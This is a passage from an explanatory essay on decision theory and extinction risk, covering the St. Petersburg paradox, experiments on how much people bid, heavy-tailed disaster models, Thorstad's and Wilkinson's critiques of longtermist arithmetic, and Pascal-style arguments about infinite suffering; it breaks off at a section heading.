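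### A bank with limited funds

Many people first object that nobody could offer the game. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of decision theory, called anyone who offers it a liar who pretends "to have an indefinitely large bank". The Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist, and the mathematician Alexis Fontaine raised much the same objection in the eighteenth century.

Suppose the bank has 2^40 dollars, about 1.1 trillion, and pays out everything it has if the player is due more. The first 40 tosses each contribute one dollar to the ticket's expected value. The 1-in-2^40 chance that all 40 come up tails, which wins the player the bank's 2^40 dollars, contributes one more, so the ticket is worth 41 dollars. As the table shows, each doubling of the bank's funds adds only one dollar to the ticket's value.

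| Bank's funds | Expected value of a ticket | Chance of winning more than that |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 dollars (1,024) | 11 dollars | 1 in 8 |
| 2^20 dollars (about a million) | 21 dollars | 1 in 16 |
| 2^30 dollars (about a billion) | 31 dollars | 1 in 16 |
| 2^40 dollars (about 1.1 trillion) | 41 dollars | 1 in 32 |

These prices are close to what Hacking thought reasonable, so the limits of real banks may explain much of our reluctance. But those limits don't settle what the unlimited game would be worth. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, our distrust of anyone who seemed to offer the game does not resolve the paradox. The objection that very long runs of tails would take too much time doesn't resolve it either, because the bank can replace all the tosses with a single random draw.

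Hájek and Michael Smithson have a more troubling reply. Suppose you are almost sure that the bank has only 2^40 dollars, but you think there is a one in a billion chance that it can pay any prize. Because of that chance, every toss after the 40th still adds a billionth of a dollar to the expected value of your ticket. It takes a billion more tosses to add one dollar, but there are infinitely many tosses, so the total is infinite again. Lowering the chance to one in a trillion makes no difference. The expected value stays at 41 dollars only if you give the unlimited game a probability of exactly zero.

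It seems defensible to be certain that the utility of dollars has a limit. The world contains only so much to buy, and Jeffrey pointed out that printing the money for the larger prizes would cause inflation that made them nearly worthless. It is much less clear that anyone should be certain of a limit on how much utility the future could contain. Someone who thinks such a limit is very probable, but not certain, still faces the paradox.

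### What the average does over many games

The argument from repetition needs a finite expected value for the average payout to settle near, and the St. Petersburg game doesn't have one. The mathematician William Feller proved in 1945 that the average payout over N games grows roughly as log2 N, the number of times you must double 1 to get N. With Cramer's smaller prizes, the average is about half that.

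The average prize grows slowly, falling during long runs of small prizes and jumping when a rare large one arrives. It typically takes roughly 2^25 games, or 33 million, to reach 25 dollars. A casino that charged 100 dollars per game would still lose money eventually, but only after about 10^30 games.

Buffon tested this in the eighteenth century by having a child play 2,048 games with Cramer's prizes. No game lasted longer than nine tosses, and the average prize was 4.9 ducats, a little below the 5.5 that Feller's formula gives. Neugebauer also describes a 1981 computer study that repeated Buffon's experiment 1,000 times. The median of the 1,000 averages was 6.8 ducats, but their mean was 9.8, because a few runs included enormous prizes. An estimate of the game's value from a single run of 2,048 games would therefore probably have been well below the mean across all the runs.

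### What people offer to pay

In Neugebauer's main survey, student researchers offered a version of the game to 361 people, most of them students, in a university restaurant in Hannover. The prizes doubled from 1 euro up to a maximum that differed between groups. The researchers showed everyone the full list of prizes and probabilities and asked for the most they would pay to play. The table compares their answers with the expected payoffs calculated from the rules.

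| Largest prize (euros) | Expected payoff | Median offer | Mean offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.63 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2 | 2.58 |
| 32 | 3.50 | 3 | 3.56 |
| 50 | 3.78 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 4.28 | 3 | 4.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.98 | 3 | 5.91 |

The median offer rises until the largest prize is 32 euros and then levels off, although the expected payoff keeps growing. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore the less likely prizes. He puts the cut-off at a probability of 1/16 in his introduction but at 1/32 in his results sections. The second figure fits better, because people offered more for the 32-euro game than for the 16-euro game, and the two games differ only in prizes with a probability of 1/16 or less.

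The mean offers do rise almost in step with the expected payoffs, but a few very large hypothetical answers pull them up. When the researchers then offered to sell the game for 5 euros, the people who had said they would pay 50 or 100 euros turned it down. Of the 99 people who had said they would pay 5 euros or more, only 19 bought it.

Experiments with real money produced lower bids but a similar pattern. At the University of Granada, 232 economics students bid in auctions in which the winner had to pay and play. The median bid was 1.10 euros when the largest prize was 16 euros, and between 1.50 and 2 euros when the largest prize was from 32 to 1,024 euros. In Hannover lecture halls, median bids were about 2 euros or less, whether the largest prize was 250 euros, 10,000 euros or unlimited.

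The reason the bids level off is less clear. A player who followed Daniel's logarithm and ignored their other wealth would value the 32-euro game at 1.96 euros and the unlimited one at 2.00, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Daniel's own theory includes other wealth, and for anyone with a few thousand euros it predicts offers close to the expected payoff, so it fits these bids poorly. But people may well consider small gambles separately from their other wealth, and if so, flat bids don't prove that they ignore small probabilities.

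The popularity of lotteries is also evidence against a general neglect of small probabilities, since people pay for chances far smaller than 1/32. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the forum post *People neglect small probability events*, suspects that people limit how many possibilities they consider at once, and he thinks this is a bad sign for efforts to prevent extinction. There isn't yet enough evidence to choose between his explanation and Neugebauer's.

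People are also cautious about games with no extreme prizes. James Cox and colleagues offered 30 people games of one to nine tosses for 25 cents less than the expected payoff, and according to Neugebauer, most were unwilling to play. Low bids for the St. Petersburg game therefore partly reflect ordinary caution about gambling, which makes them weak evidence about infinite expectations.

### When the prizes are deaths

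Someone preparing for a disaster is more like the bank in the St. Petersburg game than the player, who pays for a chance of gain. The bank will usually owe very little but may owe more than it has. The economist Paul Samuelson thought it reasonable to ignore the small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but not the small chance of a great disaster. So people can refuse to pay 25 dollars to play without dismissing a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction as too small to bother with.

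But the arithmetic is the same for losses as for gains. Suppose a hazard kills 2 people in a year with probability 1/2, 4 people with probability 1/4, and so on up to 2^32 people, about 4.3 billion. With the small probability that remains, it kills all 8 billion. Each of the 32 smaller outcomes contributes one expected death and the last contributes about 1.9, so the expected toll is about 34 deaths a year. Every quantity here is finite, and the objection that nobody has enough money to pay the winnings doesn't apply.

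In 31 years out of 32, this hazard kills 32 people or fewer, which is less than its average. About half of the expected deaths come from disasters that kill more than 260,000 people, and these happen roughly once in 131,000 years. A historian with 300 years of records would typically find an average of around ten deaths a year and might think the hazard well understood. For a heavy-tailed hazard like this one, even a long and accurate record will usually make the danger look smaller than it is.

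Now suppose that the last outcome also eliminates the 10^17 future lives in Kent's estimate. Its probability is still only 1 in 4.3 billion, but it now contributes about 23 million expected lives lost a year, while all the other outcomes together contribute 32. Reducing that probability by two millionths of its value would save more expected lives than preventing every smaller disaster. An analyst who follows expected value must therefore give almost all the weight to an event that will almost certainly never happen, and could not wait long enough to learn whether its probability was 1 in 4 billion or 1 in 4 trillion.

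## Can the expected cost of extinction be infinite?

The estimates of extinction's cost so far assume a fixed length for humanity's future, ten million years for Sagan and a billion for Kent. But humanity could go extinct in any century, and nobody knows how likely that is. Accounting for this can make the expected length of its future as short as a few centuries or infinite, depending mostly on how much probability we give to the risk per century being very low.

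The simplest model has the same probability r of extinction in every century, and the same value v for every century that humanity survives. The chance of surviving t more centuries is then (1 − r)^t, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. If the risk is 1%, it is worth 99, and the risk must be about 1 in 10 million for it to be worth Kent's billion years. Programme E was the better choice if extinction would mean the loss of more than 4 trillion lives, which is 400 centuries at Kent's rate of ten billion lives a century. In this model, E is therefore better than M only if the risk is below about 1 in 400 per century.

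### When nobody knows the risk

If r is above zero and we know what it is, the answer is finite. Suppose instead that we have no idea, and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaging (1 − r)^n over all those values gives a chance of 1/(n + 1) that humanity survives n more centuries. That is 1/2 for one century, 1/4 for three, 1/8 for seven and 1/16 for fifteen. Each halving of the chance roughly doubles the length of the future, just as each further toss in the St. Petersburg game halves the chance and doubles the prize. The expected number of centuries is

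1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …,

and this sum eventually passes any number you name. The expected future is infinite even though humanity is certain to die out at some point, and has an even chance of doing so in the first century.

This happens because survival is evidence that r is low. The chance of extinction in a given century, if humanity reaches it, is 1/2 for the first, 1/3 for the second, and 1/(n + 1) for the nth. The true risk never changes, but a well-informed survivor's estimate of it should keep falling towards zero.

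The infinity depends only on the distribution of r near zero. Someone who is 99% sure that the risk is above 1% per century, and who spreads the remaining 1% of probability evenly between 0 and 1%, also gets an infinite expectation. The result therefore doesn't require a uniform distribution, which makes extinction this century as likely as not, something few people believe.

But the sum grows very slowly. If we stop counting after a billion years, it comes to about 16 centuries. Ruling out risks below some minimum has a similar effect, as the second column of the table shows. The third column uses a log-uniform distribution, which may suit someone who doesn't even know the order of magnitude of the risk. This distribution gives each factor of ten the same probability, so r is as likely to lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

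| Lowest possible risk per century | Expected centuries, uniform | Expected centuries, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 144 |
| 1 in a million | 13 | 72,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 17 | 5.4 million |

The exact minimum risk per century hardly matters under the uniform distribution, but it matters more than anything else under the log-uniform distribution. When the minimum is 1 in 100 million, about 90% of the expected future comes from risks between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, although the risk has only a 1-in-8 chance of being in that range. Lowering the minimum from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million makes the expected future 75 times as long, yet we could not determine from any historical record whether a risk per century is 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million.

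### What a safer century is worth

An infinite expected future doesn't make every reduction in risk infinitely valuable. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk by some fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. If each century has a risk r and a value v, the action raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, the value of this century plus the expected value of the rest. The gain is the product, f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or one in a million. Because the gain is the same for every r, it is also the same on average for someone with the uniform distribution over r, whose expected future is infinite.

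If later centuries are worth more, with values of v, 2v, 3v and so on, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is f × v/r, where r is the risk per century. At a risk of 20%, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only five times as much as the present century. Thorstad points out that this reverses the usual debate, in which people who want more spending on prevention tend to argue that the risk is high. In this model, someone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher should value the same proportional cut 100 times less.

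Programme E removes a fixed 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction rather than a fraction of the total risk, so it gains 1/100,000 of v/r. This gain is finite because r cannot be below 1 in 100,000. This century's risk must be at least as large as the amount E removes, and the model gives every later century the same risk. With a uniform distribution above that minimum, E saves about 1.2 million expected lives, far fewer than M's 40 million. With a log-uniform distribution, it saves about 870 million. E's gain could be infinite only if the model allowed later centuries to be much safer than this one.

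*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that danger can weaken the case for prevention. It examines how much people should discount future benefits they might not live to enjoy. A selfish person treats their own death and human extinction alike, since either would stop them enjoying anything. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can largely ignore their own death, because in a stable population births make up for deaths. Extinction would end births too, so its risk enters their discount rate in full. If they come to believe in a 1% annual risk of extinction, a benefit 50 years away is worth only about 60% of what it was before. This makes them less willing to pay for long-term projects, including those to prevent extinction.

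Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People may approve a project they believe will lower the risk, and lower their discount rate accordingly. This exception is large because lowering the risk is the purpose of a programme like E. The paradox seems most serious for protection that takes decades to build, such as a shelter that humanity might not survive long enough to finish. The discount is the same factor of (1 − r)^t that appears in the constant-risk model, so applying it again in that model would count the risk twice.

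### Three corrections to the arithmetic

In the later paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that published estimates of the value of preventing extinction are often too high by many orders of magnitude. One example is Bostrom's claim that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, because 10^16 lives are at stake. Thorstad objects that all those lives depend on humanity surviving a billion years. The risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million in every century to give humanity even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Many people who make such claims put this century's risk at 15% or more. Bostrom's small-sounding reduction would therefore require an enormous fall in the risk per century, and most of those centuries are beyond our control.

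Thorstad's second complaint is that analysts forget the other ways humanity might die out. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for a million years. On their most favourable estimate, the programme cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that if the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, most of those years would be lost anyway and the cost rises to $50. If the programme also lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250, compared with roughly $100 for the best work in global health. With a total risk of 1% per century, the programme would still beat that benchmark on the most favourable estimate, but not on the less favourable ones.

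The third correction would matter even if there were no risk. Estimates of future lives usually assume that the population stays near ten billion or expands to fill the available space. But global fertility has fallen from more than 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in many countries it is well below the level that keeps a population stable. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Extinction would then mean the loss of at most about 38 billion lives, including the 8 billion people now alive. That is less than ten times the toll of Programme M's catastrophe, and E needs a ratio of more than 1,000. In a shrinking population, M's catastrophe could also permanently reduce later births, which would lower the ratio further.

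Thorstad acknowledges that projecting centuries ahead from a few decades of falling birth rates is uncertain, so he also tries a very optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, preventing extinction beats spending on global health if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on, the risk has to be below about 0.15%. So even if the future is enormous, an ordinary assumption about how people behave lowers the threshold by a factor of almost nine.

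### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad accepts that prevention would regain an astronomical value if humanity were living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high for a century or two and then drops permanently to a very low level. He doubts that this is true, but even an unlikely hypothesis can add a great deal to an expected value. A 1-in-2,500 chance that the risk will fall to one in a million per century after this one would alone add 400 expected centuries, enough for E to match M at ten billion lives a century.

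*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this reply. It supposes a 10% chance that a nearly risk-free state is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping a given threat. Thorstad's points about risk then reduce the value of prevention by a factor of about 100, which makes little difference to estimates as high as 10^52 future lives. The post answers the population argument similarly. Even a 1% chance that humanity tries to create as many happy people as it can reduces the value by only another factor of 100.

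This is a good reply to anyone who calculates with a single known level of risk, because the average of 1/r can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of r. It gives much less support to the particular probabilities. One commenter objected that the argument now needs extra premises, such as a technology that can remove nearly all other dangers and a future society that wants an enormous population. Someone who finds these far-fetched might put their combined chance at 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

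Another commenter noticed a problem with the post's further claim that the expected value is infinite. If there is some chance of an infinite future when we act, there is presumably some chance of one when we don't. Both options then have infinite expected value, so comparing their expected values doesn't show which is better.

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a Rethink Priorities report by Muñoz Morán, combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth in value and finds that the expected value of the future is finite in all twenty cases. The proof assumes that the annual risk settles at some level above zero. Each further year then multiplies the chance of survival by a number below 1, which in the long run outweighs growth in proportion to the square or cube of time. The proof fails if value grows exponentially forever or if the risk decays to zero.

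The table shows the value, in years of the world as it is now, of cutting the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The cubic column is for a civilisation that expands through space. In the row with two dangerous periods, 500 years of low risk separate them.

| Pattern of risk | Value stays constant | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
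| Time of perils | 0.009 | 55,000 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 44,000 |

The same small effort is worth about four hours under constant risk and constant value, and 55,000 years under the time of perils with cubic growth. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of the second scenario contributes 55 years, about 100,000 times as much as certainty of the first. *How bad would human extinction be?*, Rethink Priorities' summary of the work, therefore seems too reassuring when it suggests that, since every scenario is finite, one with a minuscule probability won't overshadow the rest.

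The finite results also depend on how low the risk can go. In the time-of-perils scenario, the annual risk stays at 1 in 10,000 after the dangerous century ends, which makes the chance of surviving another million years less than 1 in 10^43. Someone who is unsure of the long-run risk, and can't rule out values arbitrarily close to zero, may get an infinite expectation even if each scenario they consider has a finite one, as happened with the uniform distribution.

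### A future with no average

The models so far treat the future as good. If it might be either good or bad, its expected value may not exist. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, who defended the infinite price of the St. Petersburg game, published a variant of it in 2004 called the Pasadena game. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. That means winning 2 on the first toss, losing 2 on the second, winning 8/3 on the third and losing 4 on the fourth. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

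1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order, the terms add up to about 0.69. If we take two losses after each gain, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, the same terms add up to about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. The outcomes are alternatives, so there is no reason to add them in one order rather than another. An infinite expected value at least implies that a gamble is better than any sure sum, but in the Pasadena game a player can't use expected value to decide whether to pay for a ticket or demand money to accept one.

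The Cauchy distribution has the same defect. Its curve is a smooth hump, symmetrical about zero, but its tails are so heavy that the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, and they don't cancel to give an average of zero. Repetition doesn't help, because the average of a million draws is as widely scattered as a single draw.

In *The unexpected value of the future*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022) argues that humanity's real prospects are like this. He considers the period after we run out of specific predictions, which might begin in a thousand years or a billion. By then, people may live in clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding a new one, independently of the rest. The total value is proportional to the clusters' combined years of survival, and Wilkinson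 at first assumes that an average year is as likely to be bad as good.

When clusters die out exactly as fast as they start new ones, the probability density of a large total v falls in proportion to 1/(|v| × √|v|). The chance of exceeding a total 100 times larger is then only 10 times smaller, whereas in the St. Petersburg game it is about 100 times smaller. The good futures contribute positive infinity to the expected value and the bad ones negative infinity, so the expected value is undefined. Wilkinson calls this prospect the Aquila game.

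An exact balance between the two rates would be a remarkable coincidence. If clusters die out faster than they multiply, and d is the gap between the rates, the expected sum of the clusters' lifetimes is 1/d, which is finite. But this formula has the same form as the one for constant risk, so someone who thinks d could be arbitrarily close to zero again gets an infinite expectation on each side. If clusters multiply faster than they die out, there is some chance that they never all disappear, which would make the future infinite. Wilkinson leaves infinite outcomes aside.

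Most people would give this model a low probability, but any probability above zero leaves the whole future without an expected value. Wilkinson grants that someone might reasonably give zero probability to anybody ever playing a Pasadena game. But he thinks it would be overconfident to do the same for a future of spreading clusters, since we don't know that physics forbids endless growth. A critic may answer that evidence for very large growth is not evidence for endless growth.

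If Wilkinson is right, we can't even use expected value to show that saving a child is better than doing nothing, because the expected value of the future is undefined either way. He finds this absurd and looks for a rule that agrees with expected value wherever that is defined but also covers these cases. Mark Colyvan's existing method pairs the outcomes of two options from worst to best and averages the differences. Saving the child improves every outcome by the same amount, so the method ranks it higher. The method fails for extinction, because comparing survival with extinction's fixed value of zero gives the same undefined sum as before.

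Wilkinson's own rule leaves out the worst outcomes, with a total probability of ε, and the best outcomes, with the same total probability. It then averages the rest and takes the limit as ε shrinks to zero. For the symmetrical Aquila game the average is always zero, so survival and extinction are equally good. But if good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones, say 51% to 49%, the average grows without bound as ε shrinks, and the smallest reduction in the risk of extinction is better than any finite benefit to people now alive. If the odds are reversed, the same is true of the smallest increase in the risk.

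Wilkinson accepts these verdicts and argues that any risk-neutral theory must give similar ones. A small change of opinion can reverse them. When the future had a fixed size, a 60–40 split between good and bad reduced the stakes ratio to a fifth of its former value. Here, lowering the probability of a good future by two percentage points, from just above half to just below, changes preventing extinction from infinitely good to infinitely bad. The verdicts also depend on the rule cutting equal amounts of probability from both ends. If it cut twice as much from the bottom as from the top, even the symmetrical game would be infinitely good.

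If good futures are more likely, then under the rule the choice between E and M depends only on which programme does more to prevent extinction. M would be infinitely better if more than 1 in 1,000 catastrophes like the one it prevents ended in extinction, and infinitely worse if fewer did. The 40 million expected deaths M averts would matter only in an exact tie. Almost anything a government does, from building roads to changing school lunches, presumably has some tiny effect on the chance of extinction, so the rule would rank those decisions by effects that nobody can estimate.

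### Infinite losses without future generations

Giving no weight to people not yet born avoids all of these infinities, since they come from the length or size of the future. The economist Martin Weitzman derived an infinite loss in a different way in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" concerns consumption, or how much people will have to live on, after a climate catastrophe. It assumes that consumption has a heavy-tailed distribution, so that the chance of near-total ruin falls slowly as the ruin gets worse, and that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

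The heavy tail can come from ignorance about the climate and the economy. Suppose changes in consumption follow a bell curve, so extreme changes are very rare, but we have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Disasters are much more likely under a wide curve than a narrow one, so averaging over all the widths we can't rule out gives a heavier tail than any single curve has. Past observations reduce this uncertainty, but they include few or no disasters, so we can learn little from them about how bad the worst could be.

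A simplified example shows how the second ingredient makes the expected loss infinite. Suppose consumption falls to half its present level with probability 1/2, to a quarter with probability 1/4, and so on, falling to 1/2^n with probability 1/2^n for every positive whole number n. If harm is proportional to 1 divided by consumption, a fall to 1/2^n does 2^n units of harm, so each possibility adds one unit to the expected loss. There are infinitely many possibilities, so the total is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game. Even a small chance of facing this gamble makes the expected loss infinite, as with the bank that might have unlimited funds.

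Economists usually give less weight to harms in the distant future, which can make catastrophes a century away seem unimportant. Weitzman concluded that this kind of uncertainty can easily outweigh discounting in the analysis of climate policy. Taken literally, an infinite expected loss would justify giving up almost everything we have today to guarantee some minimum consumption later.

William Nordhaus, an economist who models climate policy, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters greatly. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which don't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. Changing either the probabilities or the utility function can make the expected loss finite. If the chance of a fall to 1/2^n is 1/4^n instead of 1/2^n, the possibilities contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so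 on, which add up to one unit. If utility is the square root of consumption, as Cramer proposed for money, losing everything reduces utility only to zero, so the expected loss is finite however heavy the tail.

Nordhaus (2010) acknowledged in a later draft that economists can't use standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis when the conditions do hold. Whether they hold depends partly on values. Treating zero consumption as infinitely bad means rejecting the Continuity axiom, because no reward could then justify even the smallest chance of zero consumption.

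If we put a finite value on the loss of civilisation and count no outcome as worse, that value works in the simplified example like the limit on the bank's funds. Raising it from about a million units to about a trillion increases the expected loss only from 21 units to 41. But if the harm is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, the same two limits give expected losses of about 3,000 and 3 million units. These expected losses are all finite, but the amount worth spending on prevention then depends on the value we put on civilisation, which we can't infer from any market price or past decision.

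## What if the worst outcome is unending suffering?

Unending severe suffering would arguably be worse than extinction, which ends human suffering as well as human happiness. Anyone who gives such an outcome even a tiny probability has to decide how much weight to give it relative to extinction and mass death. The calculation depends on what "unending" means. The suffering might last forever, which would make a single outcome infinitely bad, or it might always stop eventually, but with no upper limit on how long that could take.

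### Pascal's wager with the signs reversed

The classic argument about infinite stakes comes from the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, in a note that appeared after his death in the *Pensées*. He argued that we can't know whether God exists but must bet one way or the other. Someone who bets on God stakes something finite, such as worldly pleasures, and wins an infinitely happy life if God exists. If p is the probability that God exists, the expected utility of this bet is

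∞ × p + (something finite) × (1 − p) = ∞.

The value of p doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. Betting against God has a finite expected utility, so Pascal concluded that we should bet on God.

Pascal wrote less about the penalty for betting against God, which he called "misery". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes a dispute over how bad this misery would be. Michael Martin gives it a utility of minus infinity, while Jordan Sobel takes it to be finite. Sobel's view has some support in the text, because Pascal thought God's justice to the outcast was less vast than his mercy to the elect.

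Suppose Martin is right that endless misery is infinitely bad, and compare two acts. Act A carries a one-in-a-billion chance of it and act B a one-in-a-thousand chance:

A: (−∞ × 0.000000001) + (something finite) = −∞

B: (−∞ × 0.001) + (something finite) = −∞

B is a million times more likely than A to bring about the worst possible outcome, yet the two acts have the same expected value. This would be true even if A also killed 4 billion people for certain. If some chance of infinite suffering remains whatever the government does, programmes M and E also have the same expected value as each other and as doing nothing.

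Antony Duff and Alan Hájek used the same arithmetic against Pascal. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on God, their expected value is half of infinity, which is still infinite. It is also infinite for someone who will bet on God only if a lottery ticket wins, and even for someone who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger, because they have some chance of ending up a believer. All of these plans are as good as betting on God by Pascal's standard, so his premises don't single out that bet.

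Someone who gives Pascal's premises a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true still gets the same infinite values, because infinity divided by a trillion is infinity. If that person also gives some probability to infinite misery, the expected value becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The only way to avoid this completely is to give infinite outcomes a probability of exactly zero. A strict atheist might do this for God, but it is harder to defend for every possible source of endless suffering.

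Infinite suffering can also cause problems even if we cannot bring it about. In "Infinite Ethics" (2011), Nick Bostrom considers a universe that already contains infinite amounts of good and bad. Neither preventing a war nor causing one would then change the totals. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this result "infinitarian paralysis" and point out that it threatens the theories that make the long-term future seem so important, such as the total view combined with expected value.

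One way to avoid an infinite total is to discount future years at a constant rate. At 1% a year, a person's endless suffering counts as about 100 years. But a year of agony a thousand years from now then counts about 1/21,000 as much as one today, and it is hard to see why the date should matter that much, except to people who live earlier. Discounting by date also wouldn't help if infinite suffering were happening now, spread over infinitely many planets.

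### Ways to rank infinite losses

Nobody really thinks that A and B are equally bad. George Schlesinger proposed that when the expectations are infinite, we should choose by probability. He meant the rule for Pascal's wager, as a way to choose between rival gods who all offer infinite rewards, but it works just as well for punishments. By this rule, A is better because it is less likely to end in infinite suffering.

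*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an argument about infinite rewards which, when adapted to losses, suggests that this rule has a justification beyond convenience. The adapted argument assumes that any chance of infinite suffering is worse than any finite loss. Suppose B brings infinite suffering whenever A does, and sometimes when A doesn't. If A brings infinite suffering, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the two acts turn out equally badly. If it doesn't, A brings at most a finite loss, while B still has nearly a one-in-a-thousand chance of infinite suffering. A is therefore as good as B in the first case and better in the second, so it is better overall.

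Colyvan's relative expected utility also averages the differences between two options, but it takes the difference in each possible state of the world instead of pairing outcomes from worst to best. His example is the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game in every state. Both games have infinite expected utility, but the average difference is one unit, so Petrograd comes out better by that amount.

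The method has trouble when the outcomes themselves are infinite. Martin Peterson imagined two games that each include a free St. Petersburg game as a bonus. The first game gives the bonus if the first heads is on the second toss, and the second gives it if the first heads is on the third. The first game is obviously better, because its bonus is twice as likely. But the difference between the games is plus infinity if the first heads is on the second toss and minus infinity if it is on the third, and these have no defined sum. A and B have the same problem if different events trigger the suffering. If the same event triggers it under both acts, we have to subtract infinity from infinity, though we could reasonably stipulate that two identical outcomes differ by zero. The method would then rank A above B.

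Paul Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) uses ratios instead. He measures an outcome's distance from a chosen starting point as a fraction of the distance to a reference outcome. If endless suffering is the reference outcome, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it scores 0.001 and a one-in-a-billion chance scores 0.000000001. This ranks A and B correctly. But extinction and the death of 4 billion people both score zero, because any finite distance is a zero fraction of an infinite one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that two prospects can have the same relative utility in Bartha's theory even though one is strictly preferred.

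A last option is to replace the symbol ∞ with an infinite number that obeys ordinary arithmetic. Mathematicians have several systems of such numbers, and Hájek has reformulated the wager so that a smaller chance of salvation has a smaller expected utility. If endless suffering has a utility of −W, where W is such a number, then A's expected utility is about −W divided by a billion and B's is about −W divided by a thousand, which makes B about a million times worse. Finite losses also still count, so if two acts carry the same chance of endless suffering, one that kills 4 billion people is worse than one that kills nobody.

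### Everything else becomes a tie-breaker

These repairs rank A above B, but they have the same drawback. W divided by a billion, or by 10^100, is still larger than any finite number. If a policy would certainly save 8 billion lives but raise the chance of infinite suffering by 1 in 10^100, every repair that can compare the two options ranks the policy lower. Extinction and mass death affect the ranking only when two options have exactly the same chance of infinite suffering.

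Beckstead and Thomas point out that it is hard to claim that anything we do has exactly zero effect on the probability of an infinite outcome, so exact ties would hardly ever occur, just as under Wilkinson's rule. A government choosing between M and E would therefore have to consider only which does more to prevent endless suffering.

Even if this way of choosing led to sensible decisions, the reasons for them would be strange. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, someone obsessed with infinite rewards would have reason to quit smoking mainly because a longer life leaves more time for somebody to discover how to live forever. Avoiding the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Similarly, the main reason to prevent a nuclear war would be the war's effect on the odds of endless torment, and the billions of deaths would matter far less.

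They also imagine a distant society that is almost sure, correctly, that nobody can achieve an infinite reward. It can build a utopia or spend its resources looking for infinite rewards anyway. If infinite rewards outweigh everything else, it will spend nearly all it has on the research, even as evidence against success mounts. A society with the same attitude to infinite suffering would presumably devote itself to preventing suffering that can't happen.

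### A St. Petersburg game of suffering

Similar problems arise even if all suffering eventually ends, so saying that infinite suffering is impossible is not enough to dismiss them. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and that heads on toss n brings 2^n years of severe suffering. As in the original game, each further toss adds one unit to the sum, here a year of suffering, so the expected value is minus infinity. Half of the time the suffering lasts only two years, and the chance that it lasts 1,024 years or more is 1 in 512. Anyone who goes by expected value should still choose a billion years of certain suffering over this game, although the game would bring that much suffering less than once in 500 million plays.

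Every possible result of this game is better than the game itself, the reverse of the two envelopes puzzle. Someone whose coin has landed heads on toss 40 faces about a trillion years of suffering but, judged by expected value, is still better off than someone who has yet to toss.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone negatively reckless if they would accept many years of suffering for certain to avoid any chance, however small, of sufficiently many more. They show that reckless views about gains rank some gambles above every outcome those gambles can have, even without expected value, and the same construction works for losses. Given any amount of suffering, a negatively reckless person considers a 1/2 chance of some larger amount worse than the original amount for certain. They consider a 1/4 chance of some still larger amount worse than the second amount for certain, and so on. A gamble that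 offers all of these chances at once is at least as bad as each of them separately, so it is worse than every amount of suffering it can lead to.

### When extinction is the smaller loss

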